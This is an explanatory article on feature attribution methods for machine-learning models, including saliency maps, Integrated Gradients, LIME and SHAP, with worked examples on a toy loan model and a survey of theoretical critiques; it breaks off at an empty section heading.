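# How well saliency maps, SHAP and other attribution methods explain model outputs

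## What feature attributions are and how they are computed

A feature attribution is a list of scores that divides one output of a machine-learning model among the parts of its input. These parts, called features, can be pixels in a photograph, words in a sentence or columns in a table of loan applicants. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. The doctor sees the prediction alongside positive scores for "sneeze" and "headache" and a negative score for "no fatigue", which counts against the diagnosis. For an image, the scores usually appear as a saliency map, a heatmap over the pixels.

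A large neural network computes its outputs through long chains of arithmetic on millions of fitted numbers, and nobody can read the reasons for an output from that arithmetic. Attribution methods were developed for this reason. They are post-hoc, meaning they run after training and do not change the model. The best-known ones appeared between 2013 and 2017, mostly for programs that label photographs. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) lists later applications to image generators, large language models and chemistry.

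A contribution is always a contribution compared with something. To claim that savings raised an applicant's score is to compare that applicant with another, real or imaginary, who has none. The reference input in this comparison is the baseline, and it stands for features being absent. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, put it into the definition itself. Write f for the model, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) for the input and x′ for the baseline. An attribution of f(x) relative to x′ is then a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ. Many methods also aim for completeness, the property that the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output:

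a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this gives one equation with as many unknowns as there are features, so infinitely many sets of scores satisfy it. Each method needs a further principle to choose one set.

A loan model small enough to work by hand makes the differences visible. Its score is

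f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + 2·x₂)

where x₁ is 1 for an applicant with a steady job and x₂ is 1 for an applicant with savings. Savings count double, and the score cannot exceed 1. The applicant has both, so x = (1, 1); the sum is 3 and the cap brings the score down to 1. The baseline is an applicant with neither, x′ = (0, 0), whose score is 0. That leaves one full point to explain.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

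An attribution can be judged by its faithfulness or its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

An explanation can be faithful to the model yet seem implausible to people, and the reverse can also happen. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts outside its training data. For one post, the explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class. The explanation makes no sense as a way to recognise an atheist's argument, but if it is faithful, it is useful because it exposes a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts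 the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on it. Conversely, a heatmap that highlights the dog in a photograph of a dog looks right even if the model relied on the grass.

Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a person's performance on a stated task, such as catching wrong outputs or choosing the better of two models. A faithful explanation may still not be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues note that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can see every weight.

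A decision record is the set of entries a system logged about one decision, such as its inputs, the permissions in force and the approvals. A record-based explanation is an account of the decision that someone assembles from those entries. For the loan, it could show which figures the bank received and who signed off on the decision, but it would not score either feature.

### Methods that use slopes

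The gradient is the list of the model's slopes at the input. The slope for feature i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ alone changes by a tiny amount. In a neural network, a backward pass computes all the slopes at once, working from the output back through the layers to the input. Training uses the same calculation, so the software for it is already available.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified the plain gradient by analogy with a linear model. If the score is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the slopes. Their recipe is to choose a class, run one backward pass from the score of that class, drop the signs and, in a colour image,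 keep the largest of each pixel's three channel values:

aᵢ = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

The bright pixels in such a map are the ones where a tiny change would move the score the most. This sensitivity is different from how much each pixel contributed to the score. In the loan example, the applicant's sum is 3, well above the cap, so a tiny change in job or savings doesn't affect the score, and the gradient is (0, 0).

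Researchers call this saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with the one-feature function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but the slope at 2 is 0. The plain gradient therefore fails a test they call sensitivity, which they argue an attribution method must at least pass. The test requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature receives a nonzero score.

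Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's own value:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The reason again comes from linear models, where the product wᵢxᵢ is exactly what feature i adds to the output. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives arguments for and against the multiplication. It makes maps look sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, since an edge in the image produces an edge in the product even when the slopes have none. It also hides every pixel whose value is 0. If 0 encodes black, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. In the loan example, the multiplication changes nothing because both slopes are already 0.

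SmoothGrad addresses another weakness of raw slopes, their jitter. Smilkov and colleagues moved one image by an amount too small for a person to see and found that the slopes at a given pixel swung sharply along the way, although the classifier's label stayed correct throughout. Their remedy is to average. One makes m copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, computes the gradient map M for every copy and takes the mean:

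SmoothGrad(x) = (1/m) · Σ M(x + noise)

They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies barely changed the maps. Their evidence for the method was visual, which makes it evidence of plausibility. In 2017 they inspected a random sample of 200 images from an image classifier and judged the smoothed maps more coherent than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, but acknowledged that they had no ground truth to measure against. Sarpong and Commey (2026) have since explained in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that, if the slopes keep their signs, SmoothGrad equals the exact gradient of a different function, the model's output averaged over noisy inputs. This no longer holds if the software drops the signs before averaging, as it does for the map of absolute values. The loan applicant's scores also stay at practically 0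 with SmoothGrad, because with σ at 0.2 only about four noisy copies in a million fall below the cap.

Two other methods also use a backward pass but change its rules. Guided backpropagation, as Wang and colleagues describe it, blocks the signal at a ReLU if the unit's input was negative on the forward pass or the signal itself is negative on the backward pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output value instead of a slope and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it and keeping the total constant.

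Integrated Gradients escapes the flat region by collecting slopes on the way there. The computation goes as follows:

1. Choose a baseline x′ and draw a straight line from it to the input x.
2. Compute the gradient at evenly spaced points along the line.
3. Average the slopes for each feature.
4. Multiply each average by the distance the feature travelled, xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

In the limit of infinitely many points this is an integral, where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input:

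aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Completeness follows from calculus. At any point on the line, the output changes with α at a rate equal to the sum of each feature's slope times xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Integrating this rate along the whole line gives the total change in output, f(x) − f(x′).

For the loan, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α), where the uncapped sum is 3α. The score rises until α reaches 1/3, with slope 1 for the job and slope 2 for savings, and is flat after that. The average slopes over the whole line are therefore 1/3 and 2/3. Each feature changes by 1, so the attribution is (1/3, 2/3).

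Software can use only a finite number of points, so the result is approximate. Sundararajan and colleagues found in 2017 that 20 to 300 steps usually brought it within 5% of the exact value. They advise developers to check that the scores add up to the right total and to take more steps if they do not. In the loan example, 20 steps put only six points below the cap and give scores of (0.30, 0.60), which add up to 0.90 instead of the required 1. With 100 steps, the scores are (0.33, 0.66), which add up to 0.99.

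The path from baseline to input need not be straight. Any path along which features only move towards their final values gives a complete attribution, but different paths divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to features that play identical roles. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) gave four sets of axioms, each satisfied by only integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods. They also addressed sharp corners, such as the one at the loan's cap, where no slope exists. For networks of ReLU and max functions, they showed that the scores match those for smooth approximations of the same networks.

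Grad-CAM belongs to convolutional networks, the kind of image model that passes a picture through successive layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector in a layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid that records where in the picture its pattern occurred. The last of these layers responds to things like object parts and still keeps track of position, which is why Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take their slopes there and not at the pixels. For a class with score y, they compute the slope of y with respect to every cell of feature map Aₖ and average these slopes over the map's Z cells. The average is the weight of that map:

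wₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all cells (i, j)

They then add up the maps with these weights and set negative totals to 0:

heatmap = ReLU(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Grad-CAM uses the ReLU to remove negative cells because they probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without it, the maps sometimes highlight more than the chosen class. The heatmap has the same grid as the feature maps, only 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, so it has to be stretched to the size of the photograph. It can separate the cat from the dog in one picture, but it is too coarse to show that the stripes led the network to label the cat a tiger cat. The loan model has no feature maps, so Grad-CAM does not apply to it.

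### Methods that remove features

Occlusion needs no slopes at all. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the classifier's best guess became "tennis ball". In general, the score for a feature is the drop in output when that feature alone takes its baseline value:

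aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

Removing the loan applicant's job leaves a sum of 2, so the score stays at 1. Removing the savings instead leaves a sum of 1, which is just enough to keep the score at 1. The score doesn't drop in either case, so occlusion gives (0, 0). It misses the importance of both features because either one alone is sufficient.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which removes features in many combinations and fits a simple model to the results. These features are parts of the input that a person can recognise, which may differ from the numbers used by the model being explained. They are words in text and superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) in images.

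1. Make a large number of copies of the input, with a random selection of parts switched off in each (words deleted, patches greyed out).
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, π = exp(−D²/σ²).
4. Fit a linear model g that predicts the outputs from which parts were on, allowing at most K parts to carry a coefficient. The coefficients are the scores.

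As a formula, LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z runs over the copies and Ω penalises complexity. The first term rewards a close match to the model near the input, the second keeps the explanation short enough to read, and the two pull against each other. Ribeiro and colleagues are open about where this breaks down. If the model recognises old photographs by their sepia tone, no set of patches can express its reason. If the model curves strongly even close to the input, no linear fit will be faithful, although the size of the misfit can at least warn the user.

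The loan has only four possible copies: both features on, job only, savings only, and neither. Their outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Suppose that each missing feature multiplies a copy's weight by a number a between 0 and 1, as the exponential formula does if D² counts the missing features. Fitting a constant and two coefficients then gives each feature the score a/(1 + a). With equal weights for all copies (a = 1), the scores are (1/2, 1/2). With a = 1/2 they are (1/3, 1/3), and as a approaches 0 they approach 0, because the copy with neither feature then has negligible weight relative to the others. The scores therefore depend on the width σ, which is a setting of the method and not a property of the loan.

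Shapley values average over every order in which features could arrive. The rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one after another, and credit each with the change in output at the moment of its arrival. Then repeat this for all orders and take the mean. If v(S) is the output when the features in the set S are present and the others absent, the Shapley value of feature i is

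φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

with the sum running over all sets S that leave out i. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. For the loan there are two orders. If the job comes first, it lifts the score from 0 to 1 and savings add nothing; if savings come first, they take the whole point. The average is (1/2, 1/2). Completeness holds because the credits add up to f(x) − f(x′) in every single order.

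Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP, a family of methods that estimate them for the features of a model's input. They observed that LIME and several other methods all produce explanations of one form, a constant plus one term for each feature present. Within that form, they showed, Shapley values are the only scores with these properties:

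- local accuracy: the constant and the scores add up to the model's output;
- missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets 0;
- consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, its score does not fall.

LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency, or both. In the loan fit with a = 1/2, the constant is 4/9, so the explanation adds up to 10/9 for an applicant whose score is 1.

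The price of Shapley values is computation. With n features there are 2ⁿ sets to evaluate, more than a million for 20 features, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about that number. KernelSHAP makes do with a sample of the sets and recovers the values from a linear regression like LIME's, with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived for the purpose:

π(S) = (n − 1) / ( C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) )

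C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S|. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the regression must match the output exactly at the baseline and at the input. TreeSHAP applies only to models made of decision trees and uses their branching structure to compute exact values in time proportional to the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth.

### Why correct computations differ

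None of the results for the loan contains an error. The table sets each beside the question to which it is the correct answer.

| Method | Scores for job and savings | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | Would slightly more of this feature change the score now? |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | Would the score drop if only this feature were absent? |
| LIME | equal, between 0 and 1/2 | Which weights best predict the scores of copies with features missing, when copies close to the input count most? |
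| Integrated Gradients | (1/3, 2/3) | If both features grow in step from the baseline, how much of the rise comes through each? |
| Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) | If features arrive in random order, how much does this one add on average? |

Occlusion gives the job an attribution of 0, which correctly indicates that losing the job would not endanger the loan, but does not mean that the job was irrelevant. Integrated Gradients gives savings more credit than the job because savings count double along the part of the path where the score is still changing. The doubling does not affect Shapley values, since either feature alone is enough to reach the cap, and whichever is added first gets all the credit.

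These methods have similar formulas. Deng and colleagues group gradient times input with Integrated Gradients because both multiply a slope by a distance from a baseline. Gradient times input uses the slope at the input, while Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a line from the baseline to the input. Occlusion and Shapley values are both weighted averages of the change in output when feature i joins a set of other features. Occlusion puts all its weight on the case where every other feature is already present, which in the loan example is the only case where neither feature changes the output.

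Completeness rules out the zeros, because the scores must add up to 1, but both (1/3, 2/3) and (1/2, 1/2) satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar disagreement with the function min(x₁, x₂), the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller value all along the path and so determines the output, while Shapley values split the credit evenly. Although they were arguing for Integrated Gradients, they conceded that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective. Their stronger objections to Shapley values were practical. The computation grows quickly with the number of features, and an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000. The method also evaluates the model on inputs with only some features changed from the baseline, which may be unlike anything in the training data and could distort the scores.

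Researchers dispute whether this kind of disagreement counts against the methods. Deng and colleagues assume that exactly one faithful attribution exists, so they take disagreement as a sign that some methods must be unfaithful. Sarpong and Commey reject that assumption. They argue that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, and they cite a proof that no method can meet every reasonable demand at once. The loan example gives them some support, because the scores differ even though the model fits on one line and is fully known. Attributions for a real network can also contain ordinary errors, such as those from using too few steps or samples, and a user cannot tell from the heatmap alone whether a difference comes from such an error or from the methods measuring different things.

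### What the baseline decides

If we instead compare the same applicant with someone who has a job but no savings, the baseline is (1, 0). That person's score is also 1, so there is no difference in score to divide between the features. Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all give the job 0 because it has the same value in both inputs. They also give savings 0, because adding savings takes the sum past the cap without raising the score, and the slope along the line from (1, 0) to (1, 1) is 0. The gradient was already 0 and does not depend on the baseline. All the attributions are now 0, although the model, the applicant and the output are the same as before.

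Changing the baseline can also shift credit from one feature to another. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the product x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients assigns (1/2, 1/2) when the baseline is (0, 0). It assigns (0, 1) when the baseline is (1, 0), because only the second feature differs between that baseline and the input.

"No job, no savings" is a natural baseline for the loan, but it is much less obvious how to represent absence in a photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and produces an output near 0, and suggest a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text. They warn that an output near 0 is not enough, because a tiny, deliberately designed change to a photograph can also bring a class score down to 0, and the attribution would then partly describe that change. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients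 gives every black pixel in the photograph an attribution of 0, however much the model relies on it, because the method multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Using the average of all training images avoids this, but for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, that average is a uniform grey picture, which is also not a typical input.

Another option is to average over many baselines, usually real examples from the training data. If half of a bank's past applicants had neither a job nor savings and the other half had only a job, the Shapley values for the applicant become the mean of (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 0), which is (1/4, 1/4). They add up to 1/2, the gap between the applicant's score and the group's average score, so they now explain why this applicant scores above the average.

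When features are correlated, Shapley values depend on how absent features are filled in, even if the set of past applicants is fixed. The interventional version draws their values from the reference data regardless of the features that are present, while the conditional version draws only from cases that match the present features. Suppose a simpler model uses only the job, f = x₁, and that half of past applicants had jobs and exactly those applicants had savings. The interventional version gives the new applicant (1/2, 0). The conditional version gives (1/4, 1/4), because savings perfectly predict the job, so savings get half the credit even though the model doesn't use them.

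Sarpong and Commey describe a disagreement over which version to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes because, they argue, the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the interventional version tests the model on combinations of features that never occur, in this example a person with a job and no savings, where the model's output may be meaningless. KernelSHAP uses the interventional version by default. TreeSHAP offers both that version and one that estimates conditional averages from the splits in the trees, and the two give different scores for the same model whenever features are correlated.

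## What mathematical analysis shows about attributions

SHAP and Integrated Gradients each have a uniqueness theorem, a proof that only one method satisfies a certain list of axioms. Nobody knows the right attribution for an ordinary neural network, so advocates of the two methods have relied heavily on these proofs. Critics have since examined what the proofs do not settle, and have proved other theorems about what a user cannot learn from an attribution.

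### What a uniqueness theorem establishes

Shapley's theorem treats the features as players in a game, with the outputs v(S) as the payoffs. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list three axioms that, together with completeness, leave only the Shapley value:

- symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score;
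- dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets 0;
- additivity: if the payoffs of one game are the sums of the payoffs of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

The proof needs all three. Without any one of them, some other division of the total also qualifies.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) sets out a similar list of axioms for the Integrated Gradients theorem. If a method is complete and linear, gives 0 to any feature the model ignores, and gives equal scores to models with equal outputs, it must be a path method or a weighted average of path methods. A path method adds up slopes along some path from the baseline to the input. The symmetry argument that Sundararajan and colleagues gave for the straight line covers only single paths, but an average of several paths can also treat symmetric features alike. Shapley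 values with a single baseline are an average over all the paths on which features switch to their final values one at a time. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values therefore both satisfy every axiom on the list, yet they divided the loan applicant's point differently.

Someone who accepts a set of axioms and a game must accept the scores that follow. The theorem does not show that the axioms suit the user's purpose, and in the Shapley case it takes the game v as given. The axioms also hold for v, which can differ from the model. Sundararajan and Najmi took the model f = x₁ + x₂ with two independent features that are each 1 or 2. The first is 2 with probability p and the second with probability q. At the input (2, 2) the scores are 1 − p and 1 − q, so they differ when p ≠ q, although the model treats the features identically. Sundararajan and Najmi regarded this as a violation of symmetry.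 Janzing and colleagues disagreed, because a value further from its average moves the output further from its average.

### The dispute over absent features

In the simpler loan model, which used only the job, the conditional version gave savings half of the credit and the interventional version gave them none. Janzing and colleagues work through the same case. In the conditional version, learning that the applicant has savings also tells us the job, which raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. Savings therefore get all of that increase when they are added first and none when they are added second, which averages to half. The interventional version does not use savings to infer the job, so adding them leaves the expected output unchanged.

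Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's true characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Those numbers cause the output, however the characteristics affect one another in the world, and any of them can be set by hand. Changing one number does not change the rest of the person's record, so measuring the effect of setting some inputs requires leaving the joint distribution of the others unchanged. The interventional version fills in absent features by drawing from that distribution.

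They also tested the scores on linear models, taking the true contribution of a feature to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. The interventional scores had smaller errors on simulated data and on smartphone motion data. These tests add little to the argument, because the interventional Shapley value in a linear model equals that product by definition.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on what the user wants to explain. They illustrate the use of the interventional version with a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced the top features one by one with their average values. The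 predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the conditional version attributed some of the prediction to features with little or no weight in the model. For a logistic regression, this result follows almost directly from how the values are calculated, as Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge.

In their opposite case, a biologist is searching for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted the data with Lasso, a form of linear regression that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. Ranking genes by the conditional version recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by the interventional version. This suits the biologist, who doesn't care which of two correlated genes the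 model happened to keep. Changing the model to Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, also gave some of this benefit by improving the interventional ranking.

In a third experiment, on health records of 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues predicted death within five years without using body mass index. The conditional version still attributed part of the prediction to body mass index. They suggest this could be useful, because a lender's model may rely on a protected characteristic through features that stand in for it, even if the lender removed it from the data.

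Kumar and colleagues think that neither version is satisfactory. The conditional version requires a model of how every subset of features relates to the rest, which is a second modelling problem. The conditional scores also depend on which features the analyst lists. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if A or B is 1, and each is 1 for half the population, independently. For someone with both, the output is 1/4 above average and each feature gets 1/8. If the analyst adds a third feature C that is an exact copy of B, each of the three gets 1/12. A loses a third of its score, and B and C together get more than B had alone, although the model's outputs haven't changed. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore differ because they list different features.

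Kumar and colleagues object, as Aas, Jullum and Løland do, that the interventional version evaluates the model on impossible inputs, such as rows where a column that should be the product of two others no longer is. They cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial ones KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations make the models look fair.

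*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, in which a feature is also credited for effects that pass through other features. All three versions satisfy symmetry, so that axiom doesn't help in choosing among them. Sarpong and Commey report that Sundararajan and Najmi counted at least four quantities called Shapley values, and they advise authors to state which one they computed. Janzing's argument is convincing for someone who wants to know what a deployed model does with its inputs, if the model behaves sensibly on the artificial inputs. The conditional version is better suited to questions about the population.

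### Shapley scores for irrelevant features

Xuanxiang Huang and João Marques-Silva criticise Shapley values using a logic-based definition of feature relevance. They look for minimal sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that irrelevant features can get nonzero scores, that relevant ones can get 0, and that both can happen for the same prediction.

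An irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value even in a very small model. Suppose the output is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and 0 otherwise, with all four inputs equally likely. For the input (0, 1), x₁ = 0 is enough to guarantee an output of 0, so x₂ is irrelevant. The Shapley values are −3/8 for x₁ and +1/8 for x₂.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that +1/8 is correct because learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 1/4 to 1/2. That makes x₂ evidence against the prediction, though x₁ overrides this evidence. On this view, Shapley values measure a feature's average influence, while the other definition concerns what logically guarantees the prediction.

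Relevant features with a score of 0 are more of a problem for users, who may wrongly conclude that the feature played no part. Suppose a model has three inputs, again with all combinations equally likely. If x₂ and x₃ agree, the output is their common value. If only x₃ is 1, the output copies x₁, and if only x₂ is 1, it is the opposite of x₁. At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1. Fixing x₁ and x₃ at 1 guarantees that output, but fixing either one alone does not, so x₁ is relevant. Its Shapley value is still exactly 0, because fixing x₁ raises the expected output by 1/4 when only x₃ is already fixed, lowers it by 1/4 when only x₂ is, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

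*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the misranking to averaging over all sets of features, including some that should not count. It concludes that every tool based on these Shapley values is fundamentally flawed, which is more than the proofs show. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the misranking result to Boolean functions (those whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1) with any number of variables, but does not establish how common the affected functions are.

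### Predicting a model's behaviour from its scores

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; later published in PNAS) proves that two common ways of reading attribution scores can be no better than guessing. One is to take a positive score as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output. The other is to take a score near 0 as a sign that the feature doesn't matter. Researchers studying eligibility rules for cancer trials, for example, took Shapley values close to 0 to mean that a rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

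Take two models with a single feature:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x²

At x = 1 with the baseline 0, both outputs rise from 0 to 1, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. But the slope of f at 1 is +1 and the slope of g is 3 − 4 = −1, so a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. The two models can't be told apart from the attribution alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. The user sees an attribution and must decide between a null hypothesis, such as "the output rises with this feature near x", and an alternative, such as "it falls". Two probabilities describe the quality of the user's rule:

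- specificity: the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true of the model;
- sensitivity: the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true.

Each is the figure for the worst model of its kind. A perfect rule has 1 for both. A coin flip that ignores the model has 1/2 for both, and any other way of guessing also gives a sum of 1. The theorem states that for every complete and linear method, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and for every rule based on its scores,

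specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The proof constructs models for which the rule fails. It starts with any behaviour near x that depends only on feature j. By linearity, the score of feature j is the same as if it were the only feature, and by completeness it equals the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. The function can be left unchanged near x and bent further away, where some of the baseline lies. This changes the average, and enough bending can give the score any value. A model that rises near x and one that falls there can therefore receive the same score. The construction requires a class of models that can form such bends, and ordinary ReLU networks can. The plain gradient, which uses no baseline, passes the corresponding test if the changes in question are small enough.

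The theorem concerns the worst model of each kind, which training may never produce. All the usual methods correctly recover the local behaviour of a linear model, so the theorem's practical relevance depends on how far real models are from linear. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for the models a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the score has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of these models if the baseline average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1. This is true if the baseline inputs average 0, but not in general. For example, n = 2 with a single baseline at √0.6 (about 0.77) meets the condition, but the score is roughly 0.4a − 0.225 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs differ for only about 2% of the models. The share is this small because the baseline is close to the input and the function bends little between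 them.

Their experiments are better evidence about trained models. In 2022 they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of small images. For 20 test inputs per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They recorded whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output varied unusually much. They then tried to predict both results from the attribution scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but no method did on images.

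The image results are weaker evidence about heatmaps than they seem, because the test covered single pixels, ten per image, and people look at regions. The results for tables are harder to dismiss, because users would ask about individual columns, such as income. All of these networks were small by current standards, but the theorem gives no reason to expect larger ones, which can represent more flexible functions, to be easier to interpret.

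Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To find out whether it is sensitive to a feature, one samples n values within a distance δ of the current one and checks whether any of them moves the output far enough. Suppose the output can never change by more than L times the change in the feature, and that ε is the smallest effect that matters. The test then has a specificity of 1 and

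sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so ten pixels of a watermark would take about 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%. The answer also covers only the question the user asked, whereas people often turn to attributions because they don't yet know which feature to ask about.

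### Adding one function to all logits

In the examples so far, the models that share a score behave differently. It can also happen that two classifiers give identical answers for every input and still receive different attributions. The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, the logit zₖ, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

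Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret showed that adding the same function h(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(h(x)) cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax. But it also adds the gradient of h to the gradient of each logit. Since h is arbitrary, it can be chosen to make the saliency map for a given photograph show any pattern. Training cannot rule this out, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities.

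Adding the same term h to every logit affects any method that explains a single logit, including the original saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are linear, so their scores for the logit shift by the attribution of h. Explaining a probability or the difference between two logits avoids the problem, because h drops out. The argument proves that a logit map can mislead, but it doesn't show how large a common term ordinary training produces.

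According to Bilodeau and colleagues, Srinivas and Fleuret also proved that when a model is made of linear pieces, a complete method cannot always depend only on the weights that apply at the input. In the loan model, for example, the local weights are 0 above the cap, but a complete method's scores must add up to 1.

### Recourse and robustness

Recourse is a change a person could make to get a better decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some continuous models, no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever a person could get an improvement of at least τ by moving at most a distance δ, the scores point in some direction that achieves this. If no such move exists, the scores may be anything. A method is robust if it is continuous,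 so that similar people do not get abruptly different explanations.

Their example is f(x) = x². Suppose a person can move by at most 2 and wants to raise the output by at least 2. Below −1/2 only moving left works, and above 1/2 only moving right works. The attribution must therefore be negative below −1/2 and positive above 1/2. If it is continuous, it must be 0 somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though moving either way would work. SmoothGrad gives 2x for this function, so it fails at 0.

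A counterfactual explanation, which names the nearest input with an acceptable outcome, always provides recourse, but it can change abruptly when the input changes slightly. For example, if the rejected inputs fill a circle, someone at the centre can leave equally well in any direction, and two people just on either side of the centre get advice to move in opposite directions.

The failure occurs even in a linear model with one squared term. Recourse and robustness are compatible if the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, but few complex classifiers accept a convex set. The number of people affected depends on how many have inputs near a switching point. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem is broader because it applies at any input. Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before recourse, and suggest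 returning all the workable directions instead of one, which removes the need to switch between them.

### Rankings of correlated features

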